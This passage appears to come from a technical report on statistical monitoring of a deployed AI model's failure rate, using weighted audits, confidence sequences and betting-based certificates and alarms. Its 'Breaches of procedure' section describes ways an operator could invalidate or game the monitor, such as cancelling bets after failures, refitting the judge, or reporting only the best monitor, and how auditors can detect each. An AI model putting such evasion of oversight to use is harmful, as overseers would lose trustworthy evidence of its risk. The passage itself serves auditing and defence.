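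ATLAS divides the records into groups by submitted species and camera location. It predicts the corrections in each group from earlier audits, then draws a group at random, favoring large groups with uncertain corrections. An expert checks a random record from that group. ATLAS uses the result, weighted by inverse probability, to correct the prediction, then builds a confidence sequence with the usual betting games.

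ATLAS needed a median of 603 audits to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, while an earlier anytime-valid method needed 4,021. With random sampling, ATLAS needed 814, so most of the saving came from better statistics rather than from targeting which records to audit. On three other datasets, targeting saved 4% to 19% of the audits.

Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian shortcut for the diversity score, which needed only about 250 audits. Its intervals contained the true score at stopping in 96 of 100 runs, but at every check in only 71. Someone who acted on an early result would have had much less protection than the 96% rate at stopping suggests.

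For the assistant, the "submitted label" would be a reviewer's verdict and the "verified label" the panel's. Lin and colleagues can also construct confidence sequences for recall, the share of a species' true records that carry its label. If the species is "failure", recall is the reviewers' sensitivity, so an audit of old verdicts could supply the bound that the correction needs. But the bound would apply only to the archive audited, and Lin and colleagues treat the expert's label as the truth.

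### Breaches of procedure

Even with correct labels, the guarantee can fail if the operator breaks the procedure's rules. In general, a choice that depends on the label invalidates the guarantee, while a poor choice made before the label arrives only slows detection.

If nobody logged the review probabilities, the operator can't calculate the weights, and any certificate or alarm that depends on them is invalid. Only uniform review needs no weights. Wrong probabilities in a log are harder to notice than a missing log, but the operator can detect them by comparing the actual number of reviews with the expected number. If each of 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of review, the operator should get about 500 verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 22. A software fault that loses one in five would leave about 400, more than four standard deviations too few. The operator should make this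 comparison separately for easy and hard conversations, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

Refitting the judge on a label before using its guess for the same conversation also destroys validity, because the correction disappears and the estimate can be as wrong as with imputation. To check for this, an auditor needs a timestamped guess for every conversation and a stored copy of the judge version that made it. Rerunning that version should reproduce the guess.

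An operator can cheat by changing a bet after seeing the outcome. If the operator cancels the bet every time the assistant fails, wealth never falls, and even a very bad assistant is soon certified. A less obvious way to cheat is to recalculate the whole history with whichever bet now looks best. If the operator sets bets by a published formula, anyone can recompute them from the earlier labels and spot the change.

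If reviewers decline cases for reasons unrelated to the verdict, the game that ignores missing labels only takes longer, but the weighted game counts each declined conversation as good, which can lead to a false certificate. Declines that depend on the verdict are dangerous in both games. For example, if the assistant fails 4% of the time and reviewers decline a third of the failures because they are confusing, the recorded failure rate is about 2.7%.

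Declined cases can be treated safely in the same way as late labels, by counting them as failures for a certificate and as good for an alarm. At 500 reviews a week, the certificate can then tolerate only about four declined good conversations. The records should list every conversation drawn for review, so that an auditor can match each one to a verdict and see which reviewers decline which kinds of cases.

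If the operator replaces the model during monitoring, an alarm is still valid evidence that the risk exceeded the limit at some point, because its null hypothesis covers every version of the model. A certificate, however, may count the old model's record in the new one's favor. Suppose the operator's wealth is 10 when an update raises the failure rate to 4%. If the operator keeps betting 0.313, the wealth reaches 20 about 14% of the time, nearly three times the promised error rate. Starting a new game at the update would reduce that chance to about one in 5,000.

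To detect a model replacement, the operator has to log the exact model version with each conversation, because the supplier can redirect a general name to a newer model. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small experiment on AI in public services, the repeat runs used such a name and came about five months after the originals, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of different settings from changes over time.

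Running several monitors and reporting only the best one also invalidates the result. If ten independent monitors each have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. If all ten test the same claim, the operator can instead average their wealth, as with several bets. A single monitor then needs a wealth of 200 to trigger the alarm by itself, which takes at most about 77% more labels than reaching 20. For change detectors, Cao requires the operator to fix the monitors and their weights before monitoring starts.

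The reported monitor's log may look perfect, so this breach shows up only in a dated register of every monitor anyone started, including those later abandoned.
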